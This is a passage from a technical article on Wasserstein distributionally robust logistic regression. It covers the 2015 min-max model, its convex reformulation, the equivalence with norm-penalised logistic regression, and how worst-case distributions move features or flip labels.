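# Distributionally robust logistic regression with Wasserstein ambiguity sets: the 2015 model and the work that followed

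## Logistic regression, overfitting and the idea of a worst-case distribution

Distributionally robust logistic regression trains a linear classifier when the training data are too few or too unreliable to represent the population they came from. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the training samples. The robust version considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of those samples and picks the weights that minimize the average loss under whichever distribution makes it highest. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proposed the method using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

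### The model and its loss

A sample consists of a vector x of n features and a label y, which is +1 or −1: a patient's measurements, say, and whether the patient has the disease. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, collects the weights in a vector β, and models the probability of a label as

Prob(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y β·x)).

The margin, y β·x, is positive when the classifier gets the sample right. The classifier predicts +1 when Prob(+1 | x) exceeds one half, which happens exactly when β·x > 0, so a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates the two predictions.

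The log-loss of a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, or log(1 + exp(−y β·x)). It equals 0.69 at margin 0, 0.13 at margin 2 and 2.13 at margin −2. For badly misclassified samples, it rises by almost 1 for each unit the margin falls. Training minimises the average log-loss over the N samples, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each training sample, and minimising such an average is called empirical risk minimisation. The user, though, wants a low expected loss under the unknown distribution that produced the samples.

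### Why few samples mislead

Suppose there is one feature and two samples, (x, y) = (1, +1) and (−1, −1). Both margins equal β, so the average log-loss is log(1 + exp(−β)). This is 0.31 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10, and no finite β minimises it. As β increases from 1 to 10, the probability that the model gives to the label +1 at x = 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.99995, even though there are only two samples to support it.

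The same thing happens whenever some hyperplane puts all the positive samples on one side and all the negative ones on the other, because scaling up β then lowers the loss of every sample. Data with many features are usually separable in this way. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, start from an older result of Cover's about labels assigned by coin flips. As the number of features n and the number of samples N grow together, the data are almost surely separable once n exceeds N/2. So with 600 features and 1,000 samples, a linear classifier will usually fit random labels perfectly.

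Candès and Sur computed the general threshold for Gaussian features and found that it is at most one half. It is lower when the labels depend on the features or the classes are unbalanced, because both make separation easier. When 90% of the labels are positive and the features carry no information, the threshold is n/N = 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 samples, a finite estimate existed in every run with n/N below 0.24 and in none with n/N above 0.28.

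Overfitting can occur even when the data are not separable. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain why with a general argument that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For a β fixed in advance, the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. But training chooses the β with the smallest average loss on the samples, and the expected value of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expected values. The reported training loss is therefore, on average, at or below the lowest expected loss achievable with full knowledge of the distribution, while the true loss of the chosen β is at or above it.

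### Norm penalties, and what they lacked

The usual remedy adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

average log-loss + ε‖β‖,

where ‖β‖ is a norm and ε sets its influence. Common choices are the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ1 norm tends to set many weights to exactly zero and so doubles as a way of selecting features. In the two-sample example with ε = 0.1, the minimiser is β = log 9 ≈ 2.2, and the model gives the label +1 at x = 1 a probability of 0.9. That looks like a much saner answer. It also raises the obvious question of why ε should be 0.1.

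The 2015 paper described such techniques as "ad hoc" because Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues knew of no result for logistic regression showing that a norm penalty is equivalent to protection against a specific set of errors in the data. Researchers had shown this for some other methods. Without such a result, neither the choice of norm nor the value of ε corresponds to any statement about the data. Taken at face value, "ad hoc" is a little unfair, because penalties have other justifications. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) recounts the standard explanation from learning theory, that a penalty restricts the set of models and so controls the gap between training and test error. Bayesians read a penalty as a prior belief about the weights.

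### Training against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation supplies statements of that kind. The modeller specifies an ambiguity set 𝒫, a set of distributions that the data do not rule out, and solves the min-max problem

min over β of max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[log(1 + exp(−y β·x))].

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of β, as if the modeller chose β and an adversary then chose the distribution in 𝒫 that maximises its loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a news vendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The approach is intermediate between stochastic programming, which assumes that the distribution is known, and classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome.

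The solution depends on the choice of 𝒫. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, say that 𝒫 should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological ones, which would make the decisions needlessly conservative. It should also be easy to build from data and lead to a problem that a computer can solve.

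A moment set, the kind Scarf used, contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, or with other given moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, a distribution that puts 8/9 of its mass on the mean and 1/18 on each of the two points three standard deviations away has the same mean and variance as a normal distribution. Even when the moments are known exactly, the set does not shrink to a single distribution, so the robust solution need not approach the best one as the sample size N grows.

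A natural repair is to consider all distributions in a ball around the empirical one. Many authors defined this ball with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of q_i log(N q_i) for a distribution Q that puts mass q_i on sample i of the N training samples. If Q puts any mass elsewhere, the divergence is infinite, so the adversary can only reweight the training samples. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this among the main shortcomings of divergence balls.

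A Kullback-Leibler ball around the training data does not stop β from diverging when the data are separable, which is the case where plain logistic regression fails worst. In the two-sample example, both samples have the same loss, so reweighting them changes nothing. In any separable data set, scaling up a separating β drives every sample's loss to zero, and therefore every weighted average of the losses as well.

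Swapping the two arguments of the divergence causes the opposite problem, because a ball of radius r then lets the adversary move up to 1 − exp(−r) of the mass any distance. The log-loss has no upper limit, so if the features are unbounded, every nonzero β has an infinite worst-case loss and training returns β = 0. Total variation balls have the same problem because they limit how much mass can move but not how far.

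Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn raise a different objection, that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the samples contains the true distribution with probability 0 if that distribution has a density. This is correct for either order of the arguments, but a set can evidently miss the true distribution and still support a guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues report in their survey that balls built with the swapped divergence, with a radius shrinking like 1/N, give the least conservative confidence bounds on an expected loss in large samples. The fact that the divergence ignores distance seems the better reason to look for another kind of set.

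### The Wasserstein distance

A distribution can be pictured as a pile of sand. A transport plan specifies how much mass to move from each origin to each destination to reshape one pile into another. The amounts leaving an origin must add up to the mass that was there, and the amounts arriving at a destination must add up to the mass wanted there. The cost of a plan is the sum of mass times cost per unit over all its moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the minimum cost over all plans. Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, and Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942.

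The cost per unit comes from a ground metric on the data points. The 2015 paper uses

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|/2,

so a move costs the distance between the features, plus κ if the label changes. The label-flipping cost κ expresses how far the modeller trusts the labels. With κ infinite, no label can change.

Return to the two samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1), each with mass 1/2. Let Q have mass 1/2 at (0.6, +1), 1/4 at (−1, −1) and 1/4 at (−1, +1). One plan is:

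| Mass moved | From | To | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1, +1) | (0.6, +1) | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| 1/4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | κ |

The plan in the table has a total transport cost of 0.2 + κ/4. Another plan could fill the point (−1, +1) from the positive sample at x = 1 and make up the shortfall at 0.6 from the negative sample, but it would cost 1 + κ/4. The table's plan has the lowest possible cost because the negative class must shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, so at least a quarter of the mass has to change label, and rearranging the feature values alone costs at least 0.2. With κ = 1, the Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.45. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the training data is infinite.

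The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution, discrete or continuous, within distance ε of the empirical one. At ε = 0 it contains only the empirical distribution, and the min-max problem reduces to ordinary logistic regression. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the problem becomes classical robust optimisation when ε is at least the greatest distance between two possible data points. Unbounded features have no such greatest distance. Because the radius limits only the average distance that probability mass moves, a single sample can move much further than ε. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.01, for example, the ball includes the distribution obtained by moving one sample by 10 and leaving the rest in place.

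### Dual norms and steepest slopes

Two more definitions show why a ball of this kind should have anything to do with norm penalties.

Suppose the features may move by a distance of at most 1. By how much can β·x change? The answer is the dual norm ‖β‖*, the largest value of β·x over all x of norm at most 1. It depends on how one measures the movement. For β = (3, −4):

- If the Euclidean norm measures the movement, the worst move points along β and changes the score by 5, the Euclidean norm of β. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.
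- If each feature may move by up to 1 separately (the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry), the worst move is (1, −1) and the change is 7. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm.
- If the absolute movements may add up to 1 at most (the ℓ1 norm), it is best to spend everything on the second feature, and the change is 4. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the least upper bound on the steepness of lines joining two points on its graph. As a function of the margin, the log-loss has slope −1/(1 + exp(margin)). This slope lies between −1 and 0 and approaches −1 as the margin becomes more negative, that is, for badly misclassified samples, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Moving the features by a distance t changes the margin, and therefore the log-loss, by at most t‖β‖*.

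A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein carries this over to whole distributions. If two distributions lie within Wasserstein distance ε and a loss has Lipschitz constant L, their expected losses differ by at most Lε, as the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues explains. For logistic regression with trusted labels (infinite κ), L is ‖β‖*, and therefore

worst-case loss ≤ average log-loss + ε‖β‖*.

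The right-hand side is regularised logistic regression, with the radius of the ball as the penalty coefficient. The inequality is in fact an equality, as the 2015 paper's convex reformulation shows.

### What came before 2015

The link between penalties and worst cases was known almost twenty years before the 2015 model. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimised the worst-case residual of a linear regression when the data matrix may contain any error up to a given size. This amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights.

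Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) did the same for the ℓ1 penalty in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. They allowed each feature's column in the data matrix to carry an error of Euclidean length at most c_j. An error in column j shifts the vector of residuals by at most c_j|β_j|, so by the triangle inequality the residual norm grows by at most the sum of these terms. The growth equals that sum when the errors have maximum length and lie along the residual vector, with signs chosen so that their effects add up. The worst-case residual norm is therefore the ordinary residual norm plus a weighted ℓ1 penalty. Minimizing it is equivalent to Lasso, which squares the residual norm, after a change in the penalty coefficient.

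Results for classification took longer. Earlier robust classifiers let every sample suffer its own worst disturbance at the same time, which is very pessimistic. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) instead limits the total length of all the disturbances to a shared budget c. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). On data that no hyperplane separates, its worst-case total loss under the shared budget equals the ordinary total plus c‖β‖*. Non-separability matters because some sample then always lies on the wrong side, where the hinge loss is already rising, so using the whole budget to move that sample adds the full c‖β‖* to the loss. A sample far out on the correct side still has zero loss after a small push. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents the least-squares, Lasso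 and support vector machine results side by side.

The shared budget closely resembles a Wasserstein ball. If the disturbances add up to at most Nε, the disturbed data set lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. But Xu and colleagues moved whole samples and left the labels unchanged, whereas a distribution in the ball can split a sample's mass and flip the label on part of it.

Wasserstein balls of this type came from operations research. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues credit them to Pflug and Wozabal, who in 2007 used them to choose investment portfolios when only finitely many outcomes are possible. For continuous outcomes, the known methods relied on non-convex global optimisation, which was slow and not guaranteed to find the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoided this for a large class of problems by showing that the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein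 ball is the value of a finite convex program whenever the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The log-loss does not have that form because it curves upwards everywhere along β, so logistic regression needed its own treatment.

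## The 2015 model and its convex reformulation

The 2015 model trains against the Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution, under the ground metric ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|/2, in which a label flip costs κ. (Conventions vary. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) drops the factor 1/2, so a flip costs 2κ there.) With P̂ for the empirical distribution and W for the Wasserstein distance, training solves

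min over β of max over Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[log(1 + exp(−y β·x))].

Strictly speaking, the inner "max" is a supremum, a least upper bound that no distribution in the ball need reach.

The outer problem is convex because the expected log-loss is convex in β for each fixed Q, and the maximum of a family of convex functions is convex. The inner problem is difficult because it ranges over infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones, so a computer cannot search through them one by one. Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper reformulates the whole min-max problem as a convex program with about as many variables as there are samples and features.

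### From a ball of distributions to a single price

Take any Q in the ball, together with a transport plan that turns P̂ into Q at a cost of at most ε. All the mass of P̂ sits on the N training samples, 1/N on each, so the plan only has to specify where each sample's share goes. Let Q_i be the distribution of destinations for sample i. Then Q is the average of Q_1, …, Q_N, and the inner problem becomes

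maximise (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[log(1 + exp(−y β·x))]

subject to (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[d((x, y), (x_i, y_i))] ≤ ε.

Both lines are linear in the Q_i, so this is a linear program with infinitely many variables. Only one constraint, the shared budget ε, links the samples.

The next step splits each Q_i by label into two parts whose masses add to 1. Each unit of mass moved to x travels a distance of ‖x − x_i‖ if it keeps the label y_i, and ‖x − x_i‖ + κ if it takes the opposite label. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues needed this step because they built on a theorem of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn that assumes every component of the data is continuous. Each part satisfies this assumption because it is defined on the n-dimensional feature space alone.

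Now remove the budget and charge for movement instead. Let the adversary pay a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of transport cost, and give it a lump sum λε in return. Any Q in the ball has a transport cost of at most ε, so the lump sum covers its payments and the adversary is no worse off than before. For every λ, therefore,

worst-case loss ≤ λε + (1/N) Σ max over (x, y) of [log(1 + exp(−y β·x)) − λ d((x, y), (x_i, y_i))].

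Without a shared budget, the adversary can treat each sample separately. It can do no better than to move all of a sample's mass to the point that maximizes its objective, so a maximum over points replaces the maximum over distributions.

This inequality is weak duality, but the theorem requires strong duality, meaning that the two sides are equal at the best λ. The 2015 paper gets this from Alexander Shapiro's general result on linear programs with infinitely many variables, which applies whenever ε > 0. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a proof that is much easier to follow because it uses only convex duality for functions of one variable.

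For a fixed loss function, the worst-case expected loss V(r) never decreases as the radius r grows, and it is concave in r. To see why it is concave, suppose Q lies within Wasserstein distance r of P̂, and Q′ within r′. Using each transport plan for half of the mass gives a plan between P̂ and the even mixture of Q and Q′, so the mixture lies within (r + r′)/2 of P̂. Its expected loss is the average of the expected losses under Q and Q′, so V((r + r′)/2) is at least the average of V(r) and V(r′).

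At any r > 0, the value of a concave function is the smallest height at r of any straight line that lies on or above the function everywhere. Among lines of slope λ, the lowest one that stays on or above V meets the vertical axis at the maximum over r of V(r) − λr. This intercept is the maximum, over all distributions, of the expected loss minus λ times the distance from P̂, so it equals the average of the per-sample maxima above. V(ε) is the smallest height of these lines at ε, and therefore equals the right-hand side minimised over λ.

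The proof by Zhang and colleagues allows infinite transport costs, so it covers infinite κ. But it requires a positive radius, because V can jump at zero. In their example, all the data lie at the point 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. V(0) is 0, but V(r) is 1 for every positive r, because moving all the mass an arbitrarily small distance raises the loss to 1. The logistic model has no such jump, because the log-loss changes gradually with the features and flipping a label has a positive transport cost.

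### Removing the maximum over the features

What remains is to find, for each sample and each of the two labels, the most profitable feature vector. If the label stays the same, the quantity to maximise over x is

log(1 + exp(−y_i β·x)) − λ‖x − x_i‖.

If the label flips, the sign in the exponent changes and the constant λκ comes off. The same lemma handles both cases, because β and −β have the same dual norm:

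sup over x of [log(1 + exp(−β·x)) − λ‖x − x_i‖] = log(1 + exp(−β·x_i)) if ‖β‖* ≤ λ, and +∞ otherwise.

In other words, either staying put is optimal or the adversary's profit has no limit.

The statement of the lemma in the 2015 paper misprints +∞ as −∞. The paper's own proof arrives at +∞, and the supremum cannot be −∞ because x = x_i already gives a finite value. The sign matters for the theorem, too. With −∞, any λ below ‖β‖* would trivially satisfy the constraints on that sample, so the program would no longer enforce λ ≥ ‖β‖*. The 2019 paper by the same authors prints the right sign.

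The quickest proof uses slopes. Moving the features by a distance t changes the log-loss by at most t‖β‖* and costs λt. If λ ≥ ‖β‖*, no move pays for itself. If λ < ‖β‖*, choose a direction u of norm 1 with β·u = ‖β‖* and move from x_i to x_i − tu. The exponent −β·x rises to t‖β‖* − β·x_i, and log(1 + exp(z)) is always larger than z, so the profit exceeds

t(‖β‖* − λ) − β·x_i,

which grows without limit in t.

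For example, take one feature, β = 2 and the sample (1, +1), whose log-loss is 0.13. If the penalty is λ = 1 per unit of distance, moving the feature from 1 to −9 gives a loss of 18 and a penalty of 10, so the loss minus the penalty is 8. Moving it to −99 raises that difference to 98. At λ = 2 the difference is about −2 for both moves, so the adversary does better by leaving the sample where it is, which gives 0.13.

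Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues took a longer route. The function to maximise is a difference of two convex functions, and such functions are hard to maximise in general. They therefore rewrote the log-loss as the upper envelope of its tangent lines:

log(1 + exp(−t)) = max over θ in [0, 1] of [H(θ) − θt], where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ).

The function −H is the convex conjugate of the log-loss, up to the sign of its argument. For a fixed θ the loss is linear in x, so −θβ·x − λ‖x − x_i‖ is maximised at x_i if θ‖β‖* ≤ λ and is unbounded above otherwise. When ‖β‖* ≤ λ, every θ between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, and maximising over θ recovers the log-loss at x_i. When ‖β‖* > λ, any θ close enough to 1 violates it, so the supremum is +∞.

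The printed proof contains a second slip. It gives [0, 1] as the interval on which the conjugate is finite, but the slopes of the log-loss lie between −1 and 0, so the interval should be [−1, 0]. This slip is harmless because θ affects the norm only through its absolute value. The slope argument reaches the same result in a few lines, so the conjugate machinery seems unnecessary for the log-loss.

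Both proofs let x take any value in n-dimensional space, but real features are often restricted. Pixel intensities, for instance, lie in a fixed range. Restricting the features leaves the adversary fewer options, so the formula then gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that may be too pessimistic. According to the 2019 paper, the logistic problem becomes intractable when the features must stay in a bounded set, though Luo and Mehrotra devised a decomposition algorithm that can still handle it.

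### The final program

Write s_i for the larger of sample i's two maxima, one for each label. Minimising over β as well as λ gives Theorem 1. For ε > 0, the min-max problem has the same value and the same optimal β as

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over β, λ and s_1, …, s_N

subject to, for every sample i,

log(1 + exp(−y_i β·x_i)) ≤ s_i,

log(1 + exp(y_i β·x_i)) − λκ ≤ s_i,

and ‖β‖* ≤ λ.

Each line corresponds to a step of the derivation:

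- The objective adds the lump sum λε to the average of the s_i, the most that the adversary can extract from each sample at the price λ.
- The first constraint covers the option of leaving sample i untouched. Its left-hand side is the ordinary log-loss.
- The second constraint covers flipping the label of sample i without moving its features. Its left-hand side is the loss under the wrong label, minus the price of the flip.
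- The norm constraint keeps λ high enough that moving features never brings an unlimited profit.

For a fixed β, the optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius.

The program has n + N + 1 variables and 2N + 1 constraints. With n = 10 features and N = 1,000 samples, that is 1,011 variables and 2,001 constraints. The program is convex because the log-loss is convex in β, a norm is convex, and λκ is linear in λ, where κ is a constant chosen by the modeller. The form of the norm constraint depends on the ground metric. If the ℓ1 norm measures feature distances, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the constraint is equivalent to 2n linear inequalities. With the Euclidean norm, it is a second-order cone constraint, which standard convex solvers handle routinely.

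The adversary can move features, but no moved features appear in the program because the constraint λ ≥ ‖β‖* captures the whole effect of moving them. A larger λ increases the term λε.

### Trusted labels and the norm penalty

Let κ be infinite. The second group of constraints then drops out, since no finite s_i could violate it. Each s_i falls to the ordinary log-loss of its sample, λ falls to its lower limit ‖β‖*, and the program becomes

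minimise (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i β·x_i)) + ε‖β‖*.

This is regularised logistic regression. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem already implied that this expression is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Theorem 1 shows that the two are equal.

For infinite κ, the 2015 paper thus supplied the link that its authors had found missing for logistic regression. In the example with the two samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1), a penalty of ε = 0.1 gave β = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The average log-loss at that β is 0.105, and the penalty adds 0.22. The total of 0.325 is the supremum of the expected log-loss over all distributions reachable by moving the mass of the two samples, which are 2 apart, by 0.1 on average. This result turns the choice of ε into a question about the data, though it doesn't establish whether 0.1 is the right value. It also shows that ε has units, so if all the features are multiplied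 by 10, ε must be multiplied by 10 to mean the same thing.

The choice of penalty also implies an assumption about errors in the features. An ℓ1 penalty corresponds to the ℓ∞ ground norm, under which shifting every feature by 0.1 counts as the same distance as shifting one feature by 0.1. An ℓ2 penalty corresponds to Euclidean distance. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues noted in 2019 that, in general, the penalty on a weight vector is highest when the ground norm assigns the shortest distance to moving probability mass along it. In earlier work on support vector machines, Xu and colleagues had observed that the common practice of rescaling features to similar variances before training amounts, from the robust point of view, to assuming larger errors in the features that vary more.

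For a fixed β and infinite κ, the worst-case loss increases linearly in ε with slope ‖β‖*. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses this slope, evaluated at the ordinary logistic regression solution, to measure how sensitive that solution is to errors in the distribution. On separable data, the weights grow without limit, and so does the slope.

### When the weights vanish

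When the radius is large enough, β = 0 is optimal. At β = 0 every margin is 0 and every sample has a log-loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever the distribution, so the optimal worst-case loss never exceeds log 2 at any radius. For regularised logistic regression, one can calculate exactly when β = 0 becomes optimal.

At margin 0 the log-loss has slope −1/2, so the gradient of the average log-loss at β = 0 is −g, where

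g = (1/2N) Σ y_i x_i.

A convex function lies above its tangent plane, so for every β

average log-loss + ε‖β‖* ≥ log 2 − g·β + ε‖β‖* ≥ log 2 + (ε − ‖g‖)‖β‖*.

The second step uses the inequality g·β ≤ ‖g‖ ‖β‖*, which follows from the definition of the dual norm. If ε ≥ ‖g‖, no β can do better than log 2, and β = 0 is optimal. Suppose instead that ε < ‖g‖. Some direction β with ‖β‖* = 1 satisfies g·β = ‖g‖, and a short step of length t along it changes the objective by about −t(‖g‖ − ε), which is negative. So β = 0 is optimal exactly when

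ε ≥ ‖(1/2N) Σ y_i x_i‖.

The norm here is the one that measures feature distances, not its dual.

In the two-sample example, the threshold is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the formula β = log(1/ε − 1), which gave log 9 at ε = 0.1, reaches zero there. If half the samples are positive, the threshold is a quarter of the distance between the average positive sample and the average negative one, so classes with close averages get nonzero weights only when the ball is small. With several features, the threshold depends on the ground norm. For g = (0.3, 0.1), it is 0.3 under the ℓ∞ norm, 0.32 under the Euclidean norm and 0.4 under the ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ∞ case, which gives the ℓ1 penalty, only the first feature has a nonzero weight when ε is just below 0.3.

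Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007), in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, had derived the corresponding threshold for the ℓ1 penalty when the model also has an intercept, an unpenalized constant added to β·x. If a share p of the samples is positive, their threshold is p(1 − p) times the largest difference between the class averages in any single feature. They describe it as the upper end of the useful range of the penalty coefficient, and its main practical value here is likewise as an upper limit when searching for a good radius.

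The 2015 model has no intercept, which can change the threshold considerably. Suppose that 90% of the samples are positive and that a single feature averages 1 in both classes. The feature's average does not help distinguish the classes, and with an intercept the threshold is 0. Without one, the threshold is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, because the model uses the feature as a substitute for the intercept. One can supply an intercept by adding a constant feature, and its weight stays out of the penalty if the transport metric assigns infinite distance to any change in that feature.

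A finite κ can only lower the threshold, because it gives the adversary more options. These raise the worst-case loss of other weight vectors, but the loss at β = 0 stays at log 2. In a simulation with 10 features, 100 samples and κ = 1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found weights close to zero at radii of 0.1 and above.

### What infinite κ assumes about labels

Kuhn and colleagues describe infinite κ as uncertainty about the inputs but none about the outputs. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019), which develops a faster solver for the program of Theorem 1, gives the same interpretation.

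In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argued that setting κ to infinity means assuming that the recorded labels are exact and that the label is a deterministic function of the features. They called this "not tenable in most applications" and recommended a finite κ.

The second belief does not follow. Moving the samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1) to the point 0 shifts them by an average distance of 1 and flips no label. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains the resulting distribution even when κ is infinite, although the point 0 now carries each label with probability one half. The 2019 paper no longer mentions deterministic labels and objects only to the assumption that label measurements are exact.

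A more damaging consequence of infinite κ is that every distribution in the ball has exactly the same share of positive labels as the training data, because no label can change. (The 2019 paper makes this point about regression and calls the implied model counterintuitive.) The true distribution will hardly ever match that share exactly. If the two labels are equally common in the population, a training set of 1,000 samples contains exactly 500 positives only about 2.5% of the time. When the shares differ, the true distribution is infinitely far from the empirical one, so no ball of finite radius contains it.

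Regularised logistic regression does not need an infinite κ, which weakens this objection to ordinary norm penalties. Flipping the label of sample i raises its log-loss by exactly its margin, since log(1 + exp(m)) = m + log(1 + exp(−m)). The margin is at most ‖β‖* ‖x_i‖, and so at most λ‖x_i‖. If κ is at least as large as the norm of the longest feature vector in the training data, a flip never raises the loss by more than the penalty λκ. The second group of constraints is then redundant for every β, and the program is again regularised logistic regression.

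In the two-sample example, any κ of 1 or more gives the same weights as an infinite κ, but the balls differ. The ball with finite κ contains distributions with flipped labels, and at a sufficient radius it can contain the true distribution. A norm penalty is therefore as consistent with believing that labels can be wrong, with κ at least the length of the longest feature vector, as it is with assuming perfect labels. Such a κ still places too much trust in the labels for someone who thinks labelling errors are common, and a smaller κ gives a different model.

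### Squared norms

Many practitioners use the squared Euclidean norm, c‖β‖₂², as the penalty. It is smooth, and Koh and colleagues note that standard methods easily minimise the resulting objective. The worst-case loss in the 2015 model instead contains the norm itself, and no choice of radius or ground metric turns that into a square.

The mismatch would arise with any fixed ambiguity set, because none has a worst-case log-loss equal to the average log-loss plus c‖β‖₂² for any c > 0. Doubling β doubles every margin, and the log-loss grows at most linearly with the size of the margin. If the worst-case log-loss is finite for every β, it therefore grows at most linearly as β is scaled up, and a squared penalty eventually exceeds it. Even linear regression with a squared loss does not lead to a separate squared penalty. For a type-2 Wasserstein ball, which limits the average squared distance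 instead of the average distance, Kuhn and colleagues report a worst-case loss equal to the square of the sum of the root mean squared error and ε‖β‖*.

The two penalties are nevertheless close relatives. The 2019 paper, drawing on a result of Xu and colleagues, states that they produce the same solutions once one matches the coefficients. The gradient of c‖β‖₂² is 2cβ, and away from zero the gradient of ε‖β‖₂ is εβ/‖β‖₂. These agree at the fitted weights if

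ε = 2c‖β‖₂.

Someone who has trained with a squared penalty can therefore compute the radius for which the weights are optimal. In the two-sample example, c = 0.023 gives the same β = log 9 as a radius of 0.1. But the radius depends on the fitted weights, so the same c corresponds to different radii on different data sets.

The match holds only for radii below the threshold, so the 2019 paper's claim that it holds for every radius is slightly too strong. At or above the threshold, the robust weights are exactly zero. A squared penalty has zero gradient at β = 0, so no finite c gives zero weights when g is nonzero. As the radius approaches the threshold from below, c tends to infinity.

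## How the worst-case distribution is built: moved features and flipped labels

For a given β, the convex program of the 2015 model gives the worst-case loss but not a distribution that produces it. To find one, it helps to rewrite the program so that moving features and flipping labels appear separately.

### The label-uncertainty term

At the optimum, s_i is the larger of two numbers: the log-loss of sample i, and its log-loss under the wrong label minus λκ. A flip raises the log-loss by exactly the margin, m_i = y_i β·x_i, so s_i is the log-loss plus max(0, m_i − λκ). The worst-case loss of β is therefore the minimum over λ ≥ ‖β‖* of

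λε + average log-loss + (1/N) Σ max(0, m_i − λκ).

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gave this formula in 2015 and described the last term as an additional regulariser that accounts for uncertain labels. For a fixed β, this term shrinks as κ grows and vanishes when κ is infinite.

Raising λ by one unit adds ε to the sum and removes κ/N for every sample whose margin exceeds λκ. The best λ is therefore the smallest value, no lower than ‖β‖*, at which the share of samples with margins above λκ is at most ε/κ. The ratio ε/κ is also the largest share of the mass whose labels the adversary can flip. With 1,000 samples, ε = 0.003 and κ = 1, it can flip at most three labels.

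When κ is finite, the term s_i falls as the margin grows until the margin reaches λκ, and then rises. For the two samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1) with ε = 0.1, any κ of 1 or more gives β = log 9 and a probability of 0.9 for the label +1 at x = 1. At κ = 0.5, the adversary can flip 20% of the mass, and λ rises to 2β, which doubles the penalty. Training then gives β = log 4 ≈ 1.4 and a probability of 0.8, which is correct if a fifth of the labels are wrong.

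This protects against overconfidence, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for samples that are already mislabeled, because s_i is never below the ordinary log-loss.

### The adversary's exchange rate

The worst-case distribution is built by moving features, flipping labels, or both, within a total Wasserstein distance of ε from the empirical distribution. Each unit of distance used to move features raises the expected loss by at most ‖β‖*. Each unit used to flip the label of sample i flips 1/κ of probability mass, and each unit of flipped mass adds m_i to the expected loss, so the loss rises by m_i/κ.

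Flipping a label is a better use of the budget than moving features when m_i/κ > ‖β‖*, or equivalently when m_i/‖β‖* > κ. For a correctly classified sample, m_i/‖β‖* is its distance from the decision boundary, measured in the ground norm. Flips are therefore worthwhile only for correctly classified samples farther than κ from the boundary. The adversary flips the farthest of these first and works inwards. Once the remaining correctly classified samples are within κ of the boundary, it uses the rest of the budget to move features. The optimal λ is the increase in expected loss per unit of budget at the point where the budget runs out.

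This is a rather odd model of labelling errors. People who label data presumably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous cases near the boundary, whereas the adversary flips the labels of the clearest cases first.

### A worked example

Take one feature, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and four samples, each with mass 1/4:

| Sample | Feature | Label | Margin | Log-loss | Distance from the boundary |
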